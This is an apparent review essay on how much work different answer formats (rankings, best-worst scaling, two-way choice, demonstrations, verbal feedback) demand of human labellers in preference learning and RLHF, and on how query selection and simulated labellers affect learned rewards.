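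Counting pairs also exaggerates the lead. Sorting a college into one of three categories carries at most 1.6 bits, so 56 colleges carry about 89 bits. A list of 13 carries about 33 bits, and 4.5 pairs carry 4.5 bits. Measured in bits, categories give about 20 times as much information as pairs, not almost 500 times as much. The list average is also sensitive to long lists, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the list's length. One participant who ranked 180 colleges would add about 330 pairs to the average for all 49. The average's 95% confidence interval runs from 55 to 1,875 pairs.

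The result for pairs does not generalize well to ordinary two-way choice. Participants took about 48 seconds per pair, twelve times as long as in the job study, because they had to think of two colleges, find them and drag them into place. In the job study, the program supplied the question and people only had to answer it, as is normally the case in RLHF. The low yield was therefore due much more to the work of inventing questions than to the difficulty of choosing between two options.

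The participants also knew something about many of the colleges beforehand, and could leave out the ones they didn't know. A labeller has never seen the clips, so sorting 70 of them into categories would mean watching all 70, although a rough sort might still be quicker than a full ranking.

Kuhlman had no independent measure of the final rankings' quality. Participants only rated how far they agreed that the ranking reflected their preferences, that they would use the system, and that they could easily express themselves. Pairs scored lowest, but the differences weren't significant. The lack of a significant difference is surprising, since the program had learned from thousands of preferences in one group and fewer than five per person in another. Theory that Kuhlman cites suggests that the number of pairs needed grows in proportion to the number of items, so five pairs should be far too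 few for a large collection. Perhaps people judged the result by whether a few favourite colleges were near the top. If so, satisfaction with a trained system is a poor measure of how well it learned.

The design also makes differences in satisfaction hard to detect, because each participant used only one interface. That may be why categories did fairly well here, while the job study, in which everyone tried all the formats, found clustering clearly unpopular. The tasks also differed, since clustering in the job study required people to choose a single best offer and decide again after every new one, while the college categories let them sort at their own pace.

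### Picking the best and the worst

Best-worst scaling is a compromise between ranking and two-way choice. People see several small sets of items and pick the best and the worst of each. In a set of five, the best beats the other four and the worst loses to the remaining three, so two clicks give the order of seven of the ten possible pairs. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* gives the example of 50 items, where comparing every pair would take 1,225 two-way choices but scoring the items would take only 50 best-worst questions. Each answer depends only on the items on the screen, so people don't need to remember earlier questions.

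Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, compared the two methods using ten life values, such as benevolence, security and power. They chose life values because these normally change over years, so a different answer a few minutes later probably reflects the method rather than a change in the person's values. One group of 101 people ranked all ten values twice by dragging them into a list. Another 100 people answered two rounds of 11 questions, picking the best and worst of five or six values in each. A value's score is the number of times a person picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the six times it appeared.

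The researchers measured agreement between the two rounds with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order both times minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Average agreement was 0.47 for ranking and 0.69 for best-worst scaling. With ten items and no ties, these averages would mean that about 12 of the 45 pairs changed order between rankings and about 7 between best-worst surveys. Some participants saw different wording in the second round, such as "pleasure, enjoying life, self-indulgent" instead of "hedonism". Among those who saw the same wording twice, agreement was 0.55 for ranking and 0.82 for best-worst scaling.

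The rankings were least stable in the middle. The value in sixth place changed for 81% of people, compared with 54% for first place and 62% for last. This matters for reward models because splitting a ranking into pairs usually gives an unstable preference between fifth and sixth place as much weight as a stable one between first and last.

Best-worst scaling took longer, averaging 8.60 minutes against 4.60 for ranking. Some of its advantage comes from collecting more judgments. Each best-worst survey gives 87 judgments about the 45 pairs, nearly two per pair, while a ranking gives one per pair. Over both rounds, the two formats produced ordered pairs at almost the same rate, about 20 per minute. If people spent the extra time making a second ranking and the researchers averaged the two, standard formulas suggest that agreement would rise from 0.55 to roughly 0.66, closing less than half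 of the gap with best-worst scaling.

Ties may explain some of the remaining difference in reliability. On average, people never picked 2.3 of the ten values as best or worst, and the scores had only about seven different levels. Ranking forces people to order values they feel the same about, and that order can easily change when they repeat the task. Liang and colleagues attribute the better reliability to extremes being easier to spot, but they didn't ask participants how much effort either format took. The better reliability also doesn't show that the answers were more accurate.

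A best-worst survey would take even longer with clips. Each item appears in six sets, so a survey of ten two-second clips would require two minutes of watching. For a ranking, watching each clip once would take 20 seconds, but the labeller would also need to replay some. The best-worst labeller, however, never has to keep more than five or six clips in mind. Which format is quicker for clips depends on how often people replay them when ranking, and none of these studies measured that.

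### Ease and popularity

The job study suggests that people don't always like the least effortful format best, since they preferred ranking even though it seemed slightly more work. *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) found something similar when it compared two-way choice with star ratings and with magnitude ratings, in which people choose their own numerical scale. Two-way choice clearly took the most time in total because participants had to judge every possible pair, yet they most often preferred the ranking it produced. They also tended to favour whichever method they had used last, but two-way choice was the most popular regardless of order.

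The easiest format is sometimes also the most popular. *Two for the price of one* (Huls, Lancsar and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of getting a complete order. The researchers randomly assigned 2,935 Australian taxpayers to one method each and showed them 16 sets of three options for reducing obesity. One group ranked the three options directly, another picked the best and then the worst, and the third picked the best and then the second best.

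People who ranked were the most likely to find their task easy and the least interested in switching methods. In the ranking group, 69% called the task easy. In the best-worst group, 63% found the first choice easy and 59% the second, and in the other group the figures were 62% and 49%. Only 27% of the ranking group would have preferred best-worst questions, whereas 41% of the best-worst group would have preferred ranking. Participants knew the other methods only from a description, so their stated preferences are weaker evidence than if they had tried all three.

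The study also complicates the case for best-worst scaling. Choices of the worst option were the least consistent, at about 0.39 on a scale where the same group's choices of the best option scored 1. Second-best choices scored 0.73. Huls and colleagues discuss earlier research suggesting that people may think differently when they look for the worst option. Ranking three options takes only two decisions and leaves no group of middle options to sort, so best-worst scaling can save little effort. Its advantage in the life values study came from longer lists.

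Which format people prefer also depends on what they want from it. Participants in the job study said which format they would want for making a decision, and those in the 2016 study judged the ranking they got at the end. Paid labellers make no decision and keep no ranking, so the overview that made ranking attractive may matter less to them, while they have to repeat the extra effort for every question.

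## Workload across other ways of answering

Researchers often pick two-way choice because they expect it to be easy for labellers. They need no skill at the task, explain nothing and answer with one click. Other ways of teaching a machine may be even easier, but few experiments have tested this.

*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) sorted these ways of answering into four types. Participants tried a simple version of each type. Half of them taught a simulated spacecraft to land between two flags, and the other half worked on captions for photographs.

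| Type | Spacecraft | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Showing | Fly the craft with the keyboard | Type a caption |
| Categorizing | Give one clip a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Do the same for one caption |
| Sorting | Pick the better of two clips | Pick the better of two captions |
| Evaluating | Mark the best part of one clip | Mark the parts of the photo that justify a caption |

The classification is based on how much the person has to look at, how much feedback they give, how many points they can step in at, and how many different answers are possible. For a ten-step clip of a craft with four controls, a thumbs rating has two possible answers. A two-way choice also has two, but the person watches twice as much. A critique that marks every step as good or bad has 2^10, or 1,024, possible answers, and a demonstration has 4^10, or about a million. Koppol and colleagues expected workload to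 rise with the number of possible answers and the length of the answer, which would make demonstrations by far the hardest.

### Harder than a thumbs-up, easier than a critique

The 144 participants, 72 per task, each answered five questions of every type, in counterbalanced order. On both tasks, people found marking the best part more effortful, more frustrating and harder to use than any other type, and it took them the longest.

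Two-way choice ranked in the middle for workload. On the spacecraft task, participants rated it as more effortful than a thumbs rating. It also took them longer than either rating a clip or flying the craft, and they were less confident in their answers. The gap was smaller for captions, where the two formats didn't differ significantly in effort, though participants found two-way choice more needlessly complex. Two-way choice didn't score significantly better than a thumbs rating on any measure of workload or usability in either task. White and colleagues likewise found that people considered two-way choice more demanding than good-or-bad ratings.

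Demonstrations were among the easiest ways of answering, even though they had a million possible answers. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people take mental shortcuts, as when someone flying a spacecraft reacts to where it is now without considering every possible route.

Participants liked demonstrations best for the spacecraft task and thumbs ratings best for the caption task, with two-way choice second in both. On the spacecraft task, they preferred two-way choice to thumbs ratings even though it took more effort, much as people in the job study preferred ranking.

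Koppol and colleagues also tried to measure workload without asking people. A circle on the screen kept changing colour, and participants pressed a key whenever it turned pink. A slow reaction suggests that the main task leaves little attention to spare. On the captioning task, people reacted fastest while marking parts of the photo, the type of question they had called hardest. The researchers suspect that these long questions gave people more time to watch the circle. On the spacecraft task, people reacted more slowly while flying than while giving thumbs ratings, perhaps because their hands were busy. Reaction times are therefore hard to compare between formats that occupy the eyes and hands differently.

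Five questions per type are too few to show boredom or fatigue, and nobody trained an agent on the answers. The results for the effort ratings also contain a reporting error. Koppol and colleagues print test statistics close to zero, which would mean no difference between types, next to p-values below 0.001. They probably printed the wrong test statistics, since their follow-up tests do find differences between individual types.

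### Guiding a robot by hand

Demonstrations take more effort when people have to push a real robot arm through the movement. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people make two-way choices about a simulated arm carrying a cup of coffee. They compared these people's NASA-TLX workload scores with those of 12 others who had guided a real arm by hand in the team's earlier study, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026).

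| NASA-TLX score | Two-way choice | Guiding the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
| Average of all six scales | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Average without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

Two-way choice was less physically demanding. This was the only significant difference, and it accounts for about two-thirds of the gap in the overall average. There is no good evidence that two-way choice required less thinking, but a moderate difference could easily go undetected with groups of 12. The participants also came from two separate experiments.

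In both groups, the robot told people which aspect of the task it was unsure about, for example how far to stay from a person. Merker and colleagues tested this explanation by having their 12 participants answer two-way choices with and without it. The explanation lowered workload, made the questions easier to answer and made the learned reward more accurate. All three effects were significant. They also varied how the system chose its questions. Focusing on the aspect that earlier teaching had covered badly improved the learned reward but didn't change workload.

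These gains are probably close to the best case, because the researchers gave the system the correct list of badly taught aspects. A real system would have to infer that list and would sometimes direct people to the wrong aspect. Some participants also disliked the narrow focus, and one wasn't sure how much weight to give the named aspect against the others. When participants ranked the four versions of the task, the differences weren't significant.

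### Pointing out the differences

Help on the screen can also reduce boredom. Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, first interviewed 12 people who had each compared 36 pairs of robot clips. These people struggled to decide what mattered, missed details and lost focus, and one called the work "incredibly tedious". The researchers then built an interface that adds several kinds of help to the usual two videos:

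- Buttons jump to important moments, such as a collision or the point where the robot releases an object.
- Charts show where a clip is unusual, for instance because the arm took a very long path.
- Early questions cover a wide variety of clips, so that people can see what there is to judge.
- After every ten or so answers, the system repeats an old question. It praises people who answer the same way again and suggests a break to those who don't.

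In the main experiment, 42 people compared 105 pairs of clips in which a robot arm moved a can from one table to another. They also answered ten repeated questions. Half of the participants had the extra help, and the other half saw only the two videos and a progress bar.

| | Plain interface | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a repeated question | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes |
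| Mental challenge (1–7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Boredom (1–7) | 4.95 | 4.19 |
| Finding the work rewarding (1–7) | 3.48 | 4.71 |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |

People with the extra help worked 39% longer but didn't report a higher mental load. This is probably because they spent the extra time looking at specific differences, which may be less tiring than searching two similar clips for something that stands out. A researcher who measured burden by time would have rejected the interface that people found more rewarding. Time per answer also fell faster in this group as the session went on.

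The loads may still have differed. With 21 people per group and ratings that varied this much, the data are compatible with the help raising the load by as much as 0.7 points or lowering it by as much as 1.2. The evidence on boredom is also weaker than it seems, because the p-value of 0.042 that Lyu and colleagues report comes from a one-sided test, which can only detect a difference in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. The differences in consistency and time remain significant with either test.

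The help improved answers by roughly enough to make up for the extra time, assuming each labeller has a stable preference and sometimes clicks the wrong way by chance. Ignoring ties, 79% agreement between two answers to the same question implies an error rate of about 12%, and 89% agreement implies about 6%. An answer gives at most 0.47 bits of information about the labeller's preference at the 12% error rate, and at most 0.68 at 6%. At the speeds in this experiment, people gave about 2.4 bits per minute with the plain interface and 2.5 with the help. They were also less bored with the help.

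Consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate. Somebody who always follows the chart will be consistent even if the chart shows something they don't care about. The help changed what people looked at. In the plain group, 18 of the 21 participants had ignored the robot's power use and 14 had ignored how hard it pressed on things, while everyone with the help said they had noticed both. The help could reveal what people would want if they knew more, or it could push the designers' criteria on them. The two groups also saw different selections of pairs, so the repeated questions may have been easier in one group. Lyu and colleagues had too few labels to train a reward model and test which group's answers gave better results.

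### Explaining a choice

Labellers can also help the system by explaining their answers. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* with 36 crowdworkers, who each answered 30 questions comparing mushrooms on six features, such as colour, shape and smell. Twelve people only picked the better mushroom. Another twelve also said which mushroom was better on each feature. The last twelve did both and described in words which features mattered.

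The system treats any feature the person doesn't mention as irrelevant. If somebody prefers one mushroom to another for its colour alone, they should still prefer it after the two swap shapes or smells. The system creates new pairs by swapping the unmentioned features and gives them the same label. With five unmentioned features, one answer can yield up to 31 extra labels. Like other derived labels, these are reliable only if the assumption behind them holds, and people often leave out things they consider obvious.

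Peng and colleagues trained reward models on the answers and measured the probability each model gave to the best mushroom. Models trained with explanations needed fewer questions than those trained on choices alone, especially when only one feature mattered. This makes sense, because a choice between mushrooms that differ in six ways hardly shows which difference decided it.

Compared with people who only chose, those who also compared every feature found it harder to describe their preferences, felt more frustrated and took longer. Those who compared every feature and then wrote a description showed no significant increase in difficulty, frustration or time. It's hard to see how adding a writing task could remove the burden of the feature questions. Putting the reasons into words might have made those questions easier to answer, but each group had different people, so the twelve people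 in the last group may have been more patient or faster.

An experiment with groups this small would also miss most increases in effort. With 12 people in each group, the chance of detecting a difference reaches 80% only when the difference is about as large as the typical spread between individuals. Peng and colleagues report only the test results, not average ratings or minutes. The tests have 11 degrees of freedom, which fits 12 matched pairs, but two separate groups of 12 would give 22. The experiment is therefore good evidence that explanations contain useful information, but it provides little support for the claim that they require no extra effort.

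Explaining was probably also easier here than in most labelling. Participants calculated the scores from a sheet that stated how many points each feature was worth, so they only had to read the sheet to name the important features. Someone judging a backflip, for example, would have to work out what bothered them about the landing.

*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which people watch one clip and ask for a change, such as "move farther from the stove", instead of comparing clips. The system records that the person prefers a hypothetical version with this change to the original. It also infers that the change matters more to them than others they could have asked for. In tests with people, the method took 11.3% less time than two-way choice and received a 23.9% higher subjective score. Part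 of the work moves to an earlier stage, because the system must first be trained on many pairs of clips with descriptions of how they differ.

### Robot users with paralysis

The strongest case against two-way choice comes from people for whom every click is hard work. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, recruited ten adults with partial or complete paralysis. They watched videos of a mobile robot fetching things in a kitchen and said how fast it should move, how close it should come and how often it should announce what it was doing. Each participant used three methods, in varied order:

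| Method | What the person did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Picked a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Free speech or text | Watched the task in phases and commented | 6 min 16 s |
| Two-way choice | Worked through up to 153 pairs | 30 min (time limit) |

No participant finished all the pairs, and on average they had completed about 41 when the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes. The comments ranged from 4 to 226 words and averaged 73. Language models turned them into rules for the robot.

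On all six NASA-TLX scales, participants reported a lower burden with free comments than with pairs. Shankar and colleagues present the scores in a chart without giving the averages. They call the reduction significant but report no statistical test of it.

Free comments took two minutes longer than the questionnaire, but participants rated them as less mentally and physically demanding and thought they had done better. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for the comments. Shankar and colleagues attribute this to one person who was still exhausted from comparing pairs, and without that person both scores fell below the questionnaire's. Excluding someone after seeing the results is risky, particularly with only ten participants. Even so, this is a second case in which the slower method didn't feel like more work, at least on some of the scales.

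### Too many pairs, or the wrong format?

The comparison with two-way choice is much less fair. People rated six minutes of talking against half an hour of clicking that they could not have finished. Almost any format would score badly under those conditions, especially on frustration and how well people felt they did.

Shankar and colleagues asked people to compare every pair because preferences can be inconsistent. In their example, somebody prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but hates a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles them. These preferences aren't really inconsistent, because the person judges speed and sound together and would put "fast and silent" low on a list of complete configurations. A system could therefore find their favourite without asking about every pair.

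Comparing 18 configurations with one another gives exactly 153 pairs. If that is where the figure of 153 comes from, comparing each new configuration with the favourite so far would take only 17 questions. Participants needed about 44 seconds per pair, so 17 questions would take around 12 minutes, while all 153 would have taken nearly two hours.

The two-way questions took participants twelve minutes, twice as long as the comments, and in six minutes they could have answered only eight or nine of them. They were also far slower than the people in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, who took about 12 seconds per answer with the plain interface. The kitchen videos may have been longer, but physical difficulty in responding probably explains some of the gap. A spoken comment lets somebody with limited hand movement convey several preferences at once.

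It is also unclear which method leads to the better robot. Participants reviewed the rules the system had derived from their comments and mostly found them appropriate, and three occupational therapists judged them safe. But Shankar and colleagues couldn't compare these rules with what the robot would have learned from two-way choices, because participants ran out of time before the system had enough answers. A fairer experiment would give each method the same six minutes, let the system choose the pairs, and have participants judge the resulting behaviour without knowing which method produced it.

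## Easier questions, wrong answers and the trained policy

Reducing the burden on labellers could improve the policy in three ways. People might answer more questions in the same time, they might make fewer mistakes, or the system might learn more from each answer. Experiments that compare formats tend to mix these effects. When Hwang and colleagues had people compare clips against a favourite, for example, the format also changed which pairs people saw. Studies of query selection separate the effects better because they change only the choice of clips. Most also fix the number of answers, so a better result has to come from fewer mistakes or more informative questions. Fewer mistakes would help most in formats with derived labels, where one wrong click can produce several wrong labels.

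### Why near-ties make bad questions

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. A robot that tries to rule out half of the speeds with one question will ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. Nobody can see the difference, so the answer is a guess, although the question would be excellent if people never made mistakes.

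Many earlier systems chose questions by volume removal, which looks for the question expected to eliminate the most possible reward functions. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical clips gets the highest possible score under this rule, even though comparing them is useless. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best pair usually gets stuck before it finds an identical pair.

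Their alternative is to maximise information gain. Let q be the labeller's answer and w a description of what the labeller wants. The information gain of a question is then

H(q) − E_w[H(q | w)]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about which answer it will get. The second is the labeller's uncertainty when answering, averaged over everything the labeller might want. A good question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the labeller can give with confidence.

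To see the difference, suppose that half of all people like fast robots and half like slow ones. Each extra metre per second adds half a point for the first group and takes away half a point for the second. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives these values:

| Pair | How sure the person is | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 m/s | 52% | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
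| 2 or 8 m/s | 95% | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Plate delivered or plate dropped | 95% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |

The clear choice between 2 and 8 metres per second gives about 400 times as much information as the near-tie. Volume removal scores these two questions the same, because its score depends only on how evenly the answers are likely to split. The last row shows that an easy question isn't always useful. Nearly everyone prefers the plate in one piece, so the answer reveals nothing about speed.

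Bıyık and colleagues also let the robot subtract a penalty, such as one for the labeller's time, from each question's information gain. The robot stops asking when the penalty exceeds the information gain for every available question. The penalty could include measured workload, but somebody would have to decide how many bits to subtract for each minute of effort. The team tested the stopping rule only on simulated users, with a smaller penalty for pairs that differed mainly in one feature.

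### Easier questions and better robots

In the user study, 15 people taught a simulated car to drive and a simulated robot to toss objects into baskets. Another 12 taught a real robot arm to reach past obstacles. In each task, participants answered 30 two-way questions, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced each one. After every answer, they rated how easy the choice had been.

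People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks, with p-values below 0.005. In the driving and tossing tasks, they were also significantly less likely to say that they couldn't tell the two clips apart. At the end of these two tasks, they watched the best behaviour according to each learned reward and preferred the one whose reward was learned from the information-gain questions.

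Near-ties are both hard to answer and uninformative, so removing them would make the work easier and help the robots learn better, even if ease itself had no effect on learning. The results therefore don't show that the robots learned better because people found the work easier. The final comparison may also have favoured the new rule. Participants rated how much they agreed that trajectory A suited them better, and A was the one from the information-gain questions. People tend to agree with statements, and the paper doesn't mention swapping the labels.

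Volume removal is also a weak baseline, since it sometimes shows people two clips they can't distinguish. In simulation, choosing pairs at random led to only slightly more wrong answers than information gain did. The user study had no random condition, so much of the improvement in ease might have come from dropping volume removal. Learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four simulated tasks. But the simulated users made mistakes according to the same formula that information gain uses to predict them, which is the best case for that method.

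### Clips that get better during the session

Choosing clips by information gain produces clips that are easy to tell apart, but not necessarily good ones. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, suspected that this makes people feel the robot is ignoring them. They compared information gain with an evolution strategy, a search method that generates clips around a central point and moves that point towards the clips people rank highest. The clips improve, but they often look alike. A third method draws candidates from the evolution strategy and then uses information gain to pick three that differ.

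Fourteen people used all three methods to teach a robot arm to hand them things and a small social robot to express emotions. They spent five minutes on each method, ranking three clips at a time.

| | Information gain | Evolution strategy | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (0–8) | 5.13 | 4.87 | 5.50 |
| Robot seems to adapt (0–8) | 4.48 | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| Overall preference (0 = worst, 2 = best) | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.48 |
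| Simulated learning, 8 features (maximum 1) | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Simulated learning, 32 features (maximum 1) | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The combination was significantly easier than the evolution strategy, but not significantly easier than information gain. People preferred it overall to both.

The combination probably didn't teach their robots any faster. Dennler and colleagues measured learning only with simulated users, and the combination did clearly better only when the robot's behaviour had many features. The real tasks had four and six features. In the closest simulation, which had eight, all three methods learned about equally well. People's experience therefore improved, but there is no good evidence that learning did.

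Participants' overall preferences matched their ratings for adaptation more closely than their ratings for ease. They rated information gain slightly easier than the evolution strategy but liked it least, although both differences are small and the paper reports no test of them. People may enjoy seeing the robot respond to their answers. This could also help explain why they like comparing clips against a favourite, which changes only when they find a better clip. Participants in a pilot had asked for a way to look back at earlier clips, so Dennler and colleagues added a box for keeping a favourite. Because every method included the box, its effect is unknown.

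### Choosing between two sensible routes

A pair can be informative in theory and still be hard to understand. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by showing behaviour that somebody might want. Their system draws several possible sets of preferences from its current estimate, works out the best behaviour for each, and shows the most informative pair. For a delivery robot, the pair might be a short route over asphalt and a longer one over paving. The system also redesigns the simulated scene, for instance by moving objects or changing the road surface, to make the difference between the two behaviours matter more.

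Twenty-five people tried this method and two others on a delivery task and on a tabletop task, in which a robot carried coffee past electronics. One alternative chose the most informative pairs from random movements in random scenes. The other followed the robot's current best guess with some random deviations. Participants answered six two-way choices per method and task. These are the median results:

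| | CRED | Random movements | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing (1–7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Match with true reward, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Match with true reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

The match is a correlation, so 1 would mean that the learned reward rises and falls exactly with the true one. Workload, ease and learning all improved. Tung and colleagues report only one difference as not significant, the one between CRED and random movements in the match on the tabletop task. Some participants got very different results from the rest on that task, perhaps because they hadn't followed the instructions.

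In simulation, random movements in random scenes were the only alternative that kept up with CRED on the delivery task, but with people they fell clearly behind. Tung and colleagues explain that these routes don't have to reach the destination and are harder for people to interpret. A simulated labeller doesn't have this problem because it calculates each route's reward directly. The gap with people therefore suggests that confusing questions led to more wrong answers, and that these made the learned reward worse.

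That explanation isn't certain, because the simulations ran for more than six questions, and random movements may have started slowly there too. Counting wrong answers would help test it. The researchers told participants what to prefer, such as avoiding asphalt, so they could have checked every choice against the true reward, but the paper doesn't report how often people chose correctly. It measures the accuracy of the learned reward, and a more accurate reward doesn't always lead to better behaviour.

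### Better questions or better answers

The coffee-carrying experiment by Merker and colleagues comes closer to separating the causes, because it varied the choice of questions independently of the help people got answering them. All 12 participants tried all four combinations, answering ten questions on each of two tasks in each combination.

The system started from a corrected estimate of what the person wanted. It kept what it had learned well from earlier demonstrations, discarded what it had learned badly and assumed that irrelevant objects didn't matter. It then chose questions by information gain, which favored pairs that differed in the aspect it had learned badly. These questions improved the learned reward but didn't make the person's work easier.

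Explaining what to focus on made the questions easier to answer and improved the system's learning. The effect on learning was very large, with a partial eta squared of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.92 for the corrected estimate. The effects on ease and workload were around 0.6. The explanations and the corrected estimate also reinforced each other, so the system learned most from people's answers when the questions were about the right aspect and came with an explanation.

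The explanations may have reduced people's mistakes by making the task easier, but they also changed how the system learned. When the system named an aspect, it treated the answer as if the person had ignored everything else, and this alone could make the answers more useful. However, the benefit was smaller in simulation. When the system named an aspect but kept its uncorrected estimate, it eventually learned less well than it did without explanations. Simulated labellers already weigh every aspect perfectly, so focusing their attention can't make them more accurate, but it could help real people.

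The simulations also suggest that the same explanation shouldn't stay on the screen for the whole session. When only one aspect had been badly taught, the learned reward peaked early and then got worse, because answers about one aspect don't show how to balance it against the others. The user study stopped after ten questions per task, too soon to show whether this would happen with people.

### Obvious answers are not the best training data

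If people make fewer mistakes on easy questions, researchers might want to keep only the answers that everybody agrees on. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested this with about 280,000 answers from 2,033 crowdworkers, who compared clips of a simulated two-legged robot that had to learn to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. People could also say that the clips were equally good or that they couldn't tell.

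After the first round of questions, the researchers trained agents on 100 pairs with the highest agreement, 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random. A score of 1 means that the agent did as well as one trained directly on the true reward:

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

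Choosing pairs with low agreement gave the worst results on every task, but choosing pairs with high agreement didn't reliably beat choosing at random, and it did much worse on walking. One possible reason is that selecting for agreement alone favors easy pairs, which can be so obvious, as in the dropped plate example, that the answers add little information.

The test covers only the first round, when the robot mostly moved at random. People couldn't judge 27 of the original 200 pairs, which left 173 to choose from, so the high- and low-agreement sets shared 27 pairs. This overlap makes the difference between the two sets look smaller than it is.

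### People and programs disagree, and it hardly matters at first

Metcalf and colleagues also trained agents on labels that a program produced from the true reward. In the first round, people and the program judged the same clips, and their labels matched for 71% of pairs on standing, 75% on walking and 58% on running. The agents trained on human labels still did better than those trained on the program's labels on all three tasks. On running, where the labels matched least, the scores were almost equal, at 1.01 with human labels and 0.96 with the program's.

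Ties are a likely reason the human labels worked better. The program never called two clips equal, whereas people often did, so a human tie could never match the program's label. When two clips of a robot flailing on the floor differ by a fraction of a point, the program still labels one as better, and the reward model has to learn to separate them. A human tie keeps their scores close together. Metcalf and colleagues think this explains the result, but they didn't test it by removing the ties. If they're right, a tie button would help the agent early in training as well as the labeller.

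Later in training, the agents trained on the program's labels overtook those trained on human labels. After the last of ten rounds, they averaged 0.96 for standing, 0.91 for walking and 0.60 for running, against 0.61, 0.80 and 0.53 for the agents trained on human labels. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to guide the robot once most clips look like the desired behaviour.

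The labellers' agreement with one another doesn't fit this explanation well. It rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people had found the later pairs too close to call, agreement should have fallen. The paper suggests elsewhere that the rise means the task got easier. People came to agree with one another most on standing, but over the course of training their labels for it matched the program's least. They may have shared an idea of good standing that differed from the built-in score. Nobody asked the crowdworkers how difficult the questions were, though their answers might have settled the matter.

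The study also provides little evidence about careless individuals, because it collected fifty votes per pair. If each person independently chose wrongly 20% of the time, a majority of fifty would almost never be wrong. Most projects can't afford fifty people per question, so tiredness would cause more wrong labels in those projects.

### Teaching people how to judge

An answer can also count as wrong because the labeller uses a different standard from the one the system assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a delivery game in which the player loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the destination. Suppose one clip shows the van collecting a coin while driving away from its destination, and another shows it driving straight towards the destination without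 collecting one. The usual formula adds up the rewards in each clip and predicts that people will prefer the first, but a labeller who judges the quality of the decisions will prefer the second.

The second standard, regret, measures how far the moves fell short of the best ones available. Even without training, people's answers were closer to regret than to the sum of rewards. In such cases, a simulated labeller that adds up rewards would give the opposite answer from a sensible person.

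The researchers taught people to calculate either the sum or the regret, then had them compare 50 pairs. Each condition had ten people. In a second experiment, people learned the method in the delivery game and then applied it to a new game with different rules.

| Standard taught | Game | Answers followed it more closely | Learned reward improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | Same | Yes | No |
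| Regret | Same | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of rewards | New | Yes | Yes |
| Regret | New | No | Yes |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that tiredness cancelled the effect of regret training in the new game. Participants had to learn a difficult calculation and then a new set of rules. Those who had learned regret reported significantly more trouble focusing and following the method than those who had learned the sum. People already judged largely by regret without training, which left less room for improvement and could also help explain the result.

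The table shows that answers that fit the formula more closely don't guarantee a better learned reward. In the original game, training people to add up rewards changed their answers as intended, but the learned reward didn't improve. In the new game, the learned reward improved even though regret training didn't bring the answers closer to the standard. The judgements about learning are less certain than those about the answers, because the researchers compared curves without a significance test.

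Changing the question requires no training. When the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", people's answers followed the sum of rewards slightly but significantly more closely. Asking about better decision-making did not significantly change how closely they followed regret. With both new questions, the learned rewards led to nearly optimal behaviour more often. Each condition had only nine people, but if the result holds, rewording the question could improve learning with hardly any extra effort from labellers.

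### What simulated labellers leave out

Metcalf and colleagues say that most research on learning from preferences relies mainly on simulated labellers because collecting human answers takes a lot of effort. They name several examples but don't give a percentage. They also call the tests that do include people cursory, because these usually cover only the new method and don't check whether the simulated results hold for real labellers.

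A simulated labeller never tires, and it can also make exhausting questions look good. A program that always picks the higher reward chooses between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second with no uncertainty, so this near-tie gives one full bit of information, as much as the choice between 2 and 8. With the person in the earlier example, the near-tie gives 0.002 bits. An experiment with perfect simulated answers could therefore rate two ways of choosing questions as equal even if one would leave people guessing repeatedly.

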